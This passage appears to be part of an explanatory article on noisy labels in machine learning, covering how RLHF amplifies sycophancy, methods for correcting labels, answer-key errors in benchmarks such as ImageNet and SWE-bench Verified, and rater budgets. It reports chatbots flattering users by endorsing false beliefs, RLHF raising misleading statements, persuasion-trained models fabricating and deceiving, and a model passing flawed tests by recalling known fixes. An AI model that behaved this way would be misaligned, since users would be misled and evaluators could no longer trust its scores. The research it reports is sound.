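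Later work explains how training can magnify a shared bias. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, study chatbots that agree with a user's false belief. Suppose that 73% of labellers prefer an answer that agrees with the user to one that corrects the mistake. The agreeing answer then scores one point higher. In the standard theory, a difference of *d* points multiplies the odds that the chatbot agrees by

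e^(*βd*)

where *β* is how strongly training pushes towards high rewards. If the chatbot agreed 20% of the time before training, it will agree 40% of the time with *β* = 1 and 83% of the time with *β* = 3. Random flips would have made the one-point difference smaller, but they couldn't have created it.

Shapira and colleagues also tested public reward models on questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For 30% to 40% of the questions, answers that agreed with the user scored higher on average than answers that corrected them. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers made a chatbot agree more often on these questions and less often on the others.

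Other studies have found similar side effects. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80%, but in one test it also increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and true but misleading statements. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) found that rewarding a model only for changing people's beliefs substantially increased misaligned behaviour, and attributed some of the resulting fabrication to deception.

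Labellers may share errors for reasons other than missing knowledge. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stressful working conditions could shift many labellers' preferences in the same direction. They propose ways to test the idea but haven't yet shown that it happens.

### What can developers fix during training?

Developers can drop or replace labels that look wrong. Some training methods do this automatically, by treating labels that the network fits poorly as suspect. One such method, DivideMix, ignores the suspect labels but still learns from the photographs. In Wei and colleagues' experiment with one worker's label per photograph, it raised accuracy from 85.0% to 95.2%, far more than the 2.8 points gained by taking a majority vote of three workers. Part of the improvement comes from better training in general, since DivideMix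 also raised accuracy with correct labels, from 92.9% to 95.4%.

The same approach recovered less on a harder set with 100 categories and 40% of labels wrong. DivideMix reached 71.1%, compared with 55.5% for ordinary training on those labels and 76.7% for ordinary training on correct ones.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) had language models relabel preference comparisons with guidance from people. The resulting labels matched a human-verified set better than labels from language models alone, and reward models trained on carefully checked data improved on all of the project's tests.

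Soft labels preserve disagreement among labellers. If four of five people prefer an answer, the training label is 80% instead of a plain win. In a reward model, an 80% preference corresponds to a difference of 1.39 points between the two answers' scores, and a three-to-two split corresponds to 0.41. A majority vote would turn both into the same label. However, soft labels also preserve careless votes.

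*A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) reports one of the clearer gains from training on soft labels. The task was to find arguments that leave something unstated. A model trained on soft labels found 70.6% of the implicit cases, while one trained on majority-vote labels found 60.8%. Labellers disagreed most about these cases, and majority voting tended to mark them as containing no such argument. The two models had different training objectives, so the labels may not explain the whole gain.

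Soft labels are less reliable when each item has only a few votes, because two votes out of three is a poor estimate of what a larger group would say. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, compared training on soft labels with training on individual votes, for example by drawing one vote per photograph at random in each round. Individual votes worked better when each photograph had few labels. With about 50 labels per photograph, the two approaches did equally well.

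A developer can also train a model to predict each labeller's answers separately, which keeps minority opinions visible. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) tried this, along with soft labels, on Arabic comments that people had marked as sexist or not. Both methods changed which comments the predictions matched people on, but had less effect on how closely they matched overall. Models trained on soft labels were only slightly better than a simple word-based model at predicting which comments people would disagree about.

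Like voting and weighting, these methods cannot detect an error that every labeller makes, so the developer needs information from outside the labels. Shapira and colleagues propose correcting for agreement with false beliefs by subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward whenever an answer endorses the user's mistake. In the example above, a penalty of one point would cancel the labellers' bias and return the chatbot to agreeing 20% of the time. But the developer must already know about the bias and have a reliable way to recognise the answers it affects.

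## What do noisy labels do to a test of a model?

A wrong label in a test doesn't change the model, but it does change the model's score. Suppose a developer tests a filter on chatbot answers that are either harmful or harmless, and counts how often the filter matches the answer key. The filter is right on a share *a* of the answers, and the key is wrong on a share *e*. If their mistakes are independent, they match when both are right or both are wrong:

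measured accuracy = *a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*

If 5% of the labels in a test's answer key are wrong, a perfect filter scores 0.95. A filter that is right 98% of the time scores 0.932, which is 0.931 from items where the filter and the key are both right plus 0.001 from items where both are wrong. A filter that is right 95% of the time scores 0.905.

The better filter still scores higher on average, but the label errors multiply the gap between two models by 1 − 2*e*. Here that shrinks the gap from 3 points to 2.7, so the developer needs about a quarter more test items to detect it.

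### Why the problem grows as models improve

When a model is often wrong, most of its lost points are its own fault. As it improves, more of them come from the key. With 5% of the key wrong:

| True accuracy | Measured accuracy | Share of lost points where the model was right |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 68.0% | 11% |
| 90% | 86.0% | 32% |
| 95% | 90.5% | 50% |
| 98% | 93.2% | 72% |
| 100% | 95.0% | 100% |

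A developer who reviews the 98% filter's recorded failures will find that the filter was right in nearly three quarters of them. Noisy labels also make progress look slower than it is. Going from 95% to 98% accuracy removes 60% of a filter's actual mistakes but reduces its measured errors by only 28%.

Shared mistakes are worse because they can rank a less accurate model above a more accurate one. Suppose the people who made the key didn't know that mixing bleach and vinegar releases chlorine gas, and a filter was trained on the same crowd's labels. If the filter passes an answer that recommends the mixture, it is marked right, while a filter that flags the answer is marked wrong. If all the mistakes of a 95% accurate filter were also in the key, it would score 100%, while a 98% accurate filter with independent mistakes would score 93.2%. The less accurate filter would still score slightly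 higher if only a third of its mistakes were in the key.

### How often are answer keys wrong?

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller estimated in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) that, on average, at least 3.3% of labels were wrong across ten widely used test sets. The rate ranged from 0.15% for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to about 10% for QuickDraw, a set of sketches. They used an algorithm to flag items for which a trained model predicted a different label. Five Mechanical Turk workers then checked each flagged item, except in the two largest sets, where only a sample was checked. The original label counted as wrong if fewer than three of the five workers accepted it, and this was the case for about half of the flagged items.

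For ImageNet, the method found errors in 6% of labels. Experts then checked 1,000 pictures it had not flagged and found problems with 16% of them, which would bring the total to around 20%. But in more than half of these problem cases, the picture showed two things and both labels were correct. ImageNet's key allows only one label per picture, so a model that gives the other is marked wrong for a correct answer.

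When Northcutt and colleagues removed the label errors, the ranking of 34 ImageNet models stayed almost the same. But the order changed a lot when they looked only at mislabelled pictures with a clear replacement label. NASNet, a large network, came first at matching the wrong labels and 29th at matching the corrected ones, while the much smaller ResNet-18 went from last to first. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that larger models may be better at learning labellers' systematic mistakes.

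Part of that reversal comes from how the comparison was made. A model that matches a picture's wrong label can't also match the corrected one. Another network, ResNet-50, had also suggested every corrected label, which gives an advantage to networks of the same family. ResNet-50 itself rose from 20th to second.

### Using language models to find the errors

Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, used language models to look for labelling errors in four datasets that test whether one text is factually consistent with another. They took 160 items from each and had GPT-4 and PaLM2 label them, averaging the two models' answers over four versions of the instructions. When the result differed from the original label, two of the researchers judged the item separately, without seeing either label, and then discussed any disagreement.

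| Dataset | Kind of text | Wrong labels in the sample | Lower bound for the whole dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNBM | Summaries | 16.9% | 11.6% |
| BEGIN | Dialogue | 21.2% | 15.8% |
| VitaminC | Claims about Wikipedia text | 8.1% | 4.4% |
| PAWS | Paraphrases | 6.2% | 3.0% |

In one item from BEGIN, the source text describes Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee for president in 2016. The sentence "She is the nominee in 2016" was originally labelled as inconsistent with this text.

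The language models helped find the errors. When they were more than 95% confident that a label was wrong, the experts agreed with them over two thirds of the time. But nobody rechecked items where the models and the original labellers had made the same mistake, so the true error rates may be higher.

Nahum and colleagues also compared types of labeller. They report F1 scores against the corrected key rather than error rates:

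| Source of labels | F1 against the corrected key |
|---|---|
| Original labels | 0.87 |
| GPT-4 and PaLM2 combined | 0.83 |
| Three crowd workers, "inconsistent" if any of them said so | 0.64 |
| Three crowd workers, majority vote | 0.53 |

This comparison puts the crowd workers at a disadvantage. Where the original label and the language models agreed, that label went into the corrected key unchecked, so a worker who disagreed was marked wrong even if they were right. The workers also had no special training. But even after the researchers had rejected about half of the submitted work, the workers agreed with one another barely more than they would have by chance (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.07), so a fairer key could hardly have made them look reliable.

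Correcting the key changed the models' scores a good deal. These are AUC scores, here the chance that a model rates a consistent text above an inconsistent one:

| Model | Original key | Corrected key | Rank among nine models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.81 | 0.93 | 3rd to 1st |
| DeBERTa-v3, first trained on similar tasks | 0.93 | 0.91 | 1st to 2nd |
| PaLM2 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 6th to 3rd |
| Llama 3 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 7th to 6th |
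| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 2nd to 8th |

Some of the rise in GPT-4's and PaLM2's scores was guaranteed. There are only two possible labels, so every correction changed the original label to the one GPT-4 and PaLM2 had jointly chosen. Llama 3 had no part in choosing which items to recheck and improved almost as much, but this may be partly because language models tend to give similar answers. Both versions of DeBERTa, a smaller model, had trained on other items from the same four datasets. They may have learned the original labellers' habits, including their mistakes, and lost credit for repeating those mistakes once the labels were corrected.

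### Tests that skilled people had screened

The disputed answers in GPQA suggest that experts' answer keys have errors too, and programming tests seem to have the same problem. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software problems that OpenAI released in 2024. A model must fix a fault in a program's code, and automatic tests serve as the answer key. Three expert software engineers screened each problem for unfair tests and unclear descriptions.

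OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of these problems, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model had often failed them. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and 59.4% had serious flaws. For example, one problem's tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name the description never mentioned, so they rejected correct solutions that used any other name.

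The 59.4% error rate applies only to the problems the audit examined, which were ones o3 found hard. The flawed problems it found make up about 16% of the full set of 500. If an honest solution could pass none of them, a perfect programmer would score about 84%, only about three points above the 80.9% that the best models had already reached.

A model can pass a flawed test if it has seen the original fix in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, the model's reasoning included a detail from the software's release notes that the tests required but the problem description omitted. Such a model can outscore a better programmer, just as the filter that shares the answer key's mistakes can outscore a better filter. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on the test.

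### Is human agreement a ceiling for models?

Many researchers treat agreement between people as the highest score a model can reach. They argue that if two people give the same label to only 68% of items, nobody can expect a model to match a person more often than that. A developer whose model reaches 68% might then conclude that it has solved the task.

A model can match a labeller more often than a second labeller does, because it can make fewer mistakes. Two labellers with a skill of 0.80 and independent mistakes agree on 68% of items, but a model that is always right matches either of them on 80%. A model that is right 90% of the time matches either of them on 74%, like the expert in the earlier example.

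Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, used simulations to test whether agreement between labellers limits a model's measured performance. Two simulated labellers applied the same rule with a lot of random variation, and each labelled half of the training items. A model trained on the combined labels agreed with the labellers at an average F1 of 0.67, compared with 0.58 between the labellers themselves. The model scored higher because it always predicted the likelier label for an item, without the labellers' random variation.

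Making one labeller stricter than the other increased the model's lead, because the model learned a compromise closer to each labeller than they were to each other. The model could lose its lead if it lacked information that the labellers used, especially if its own answers were also noisy. In 8 of the 54 settings that Richie and colleagues tried, the labellers agreed more closely with each other than with the model.

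Real models have also scored above human agreement. Richie and colleagues cite a 2017 review by Boguslav and Cohen, who found 20 such systems in six papers. Treating human agreement as a ceiling on model scores can waste money. In 2015, one team paid for a new set of word-similarity ratings partly because models had reached human agreement on the older sets, which might still have been useful.

Models tended to score higher in simulations where the labellers agreed more, so low agreement is a reason to expect lower scores. If the answer key consists of one person's labels, and that person is right 80% of the time, a model can score above 80% only by reproducing some of their mistakes.

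Better labels can show that a model is more accurate than human labellers. In the study of factual consistency, crowd workers agreed with one another 60.5% of the time, while GPT-4o matched the corrected labels on 83% of items. GPT-4o played no part in choosing which items to recheck. Workers who labelled more items did better, but still not as well as the language models.

When nobody has better labels, a developer has to rely on assumptions. Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, prove that under certain conditions a model's score against combined human labels is a lower bound on its true accuracy. They conclude that several language-processing models were very probably already better than people at their tasks. Without such conditions, a model's score can exceed its true accuracy, as with the filter that shares all the key's mistakes, which scores 100%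 but is right only 95% of the time.

### More items or more raters?

Some tests can't have an answer key, because people reasonably disagree about the answers. Kraus and Kroll give the example of software that separates opinionated religious remarks from factual ones. Nearly everyone would call "Easter is a Christian holiday" factual, but people will disagree about a remark that pities some suffering men and ends with "Bless them!" Since a majority vote hides this disagreement, developers can compare a model's answers with the full spread of people's ratings, or have people rate the model's output directly.

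Suppose a developer wants to know which of two chatbots people rate higher, and can afford 1,000 paired ratings, in which one person scores both chatbots' answers to a prompt. The difference in scores varies between prompts, with variance *V*, and between people who rate the same prompt, with variance *W*. If *K* people rate each of *N* prompts and their ratings are independent, the variance of the average difference is

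*V*/*N* + *W*/(*NK*)

The second term depends only on the total number of ratings, so if that total is fixed, the developer can reduce the variance only by using more prompts. If *V* and *W* are both 100, the variance is 0.2 with 1,000 prompts and one rater each, but 1.1 with 100 prompts and ten raters each.

If the aim is only to find the better of two models on a two-way choice, an answer key with one label per item needs fewer labels in total than a key with three. A single label from someone with a skill of 0.80 is wrong 20% of the time, so the developer needs about 2.8 times as many items as with a perfect key. A majority vote of three such labels is wrong 10.4% of the time and needs only 1.6 times as many items, but 4.8 times as many labels. However, single labels would give a poor estimate of either model's true accuracy and wouldn't show how much people agree.

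Ratings aren't independent if the same few people rate everything. Somebody who likes long answers will favour the wordier chatbot on every prompt. If the variance of such general preferences between people is *U*, and the same *K* people rate every prompt, the formula gains a third term, *U*/*K*, which extra prompts can't reduce. With *U* at 10 and five people who each rate the same 200 prompts, the variance is 0.5 + 0.1 + 2 = 2.6. With 100 people who each rate ten different prompts, it is only 0.3. (More raters from one city still wouldn't show whether people in another agree, which is what the cross-kappa described earlier measures.)

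A developer who cares about the spread of opinion on each item needs several raters per item. To estimate how many, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, simulated one model that answered just as people do and another that did the same with some noise added, then looked for the smallest number of ratings needed to tell the two apart reliably. For every dataset, at least one way of scoring the models needed no more than 1,000 ratings in total, but almost always with more than ten per item, compared with three to five in typical tests. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that even 100 ratings per item could be a better use of a fixed budget than fewer ratings on more items.

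These simulations treated every rating as if it came from a new person. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, took account of raters' habits by keeping each person's ratings together when they drew simulated samples from real data. The table shows the smallest budgets that detected a model with 30% of its answers randomly altered:

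| Data | What the score measures | Ratings needed, ignoring habits | Ratings needed, including habits | Best design, including habits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot safety | Match with the majority | 5,000 | 5,000 | 125 items, 40 raters each |
| Chatbot safety | Match with the spread of ratings | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10 items, 100 raters each |
| Toxic comments | Match with the majority | 500 | 2,500 | 2,500 items, 1 rater each |
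| Toxic comments | Match with the spread of ratings | 500 | 1,000 | 50 items, 20 raters each |

For the toxic comments, labellers' habits raised the number of ratings a majority-vote test needed from 500 to 2,500. The researchers tried only a few totals, so the true increase could be anywhere from twofold to tenfold. For chatbot safety, the number of ratings needed stayed the same, but the evidence was weaker.

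In *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) recommend adding items rather than raters when a model is scored on whether it matches the majority label. The results for toxic comments fit this advice, but those for chatbot conversations don't, since the best design there had 40 raters per item. The exact numbers may not apply to tests that developers run, because each model in the simulations gave as many answers per item as there were raters, while developers often test a single answer.

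The design with ten conversations looks especially risky. Random changes scattered across all its answers made the simulated model worse, so almost any conversation could reveal the problem. But a real chatbot may handle most subjects well and fail badly on questions about medicines, and ten conversations could easily include no such questions.
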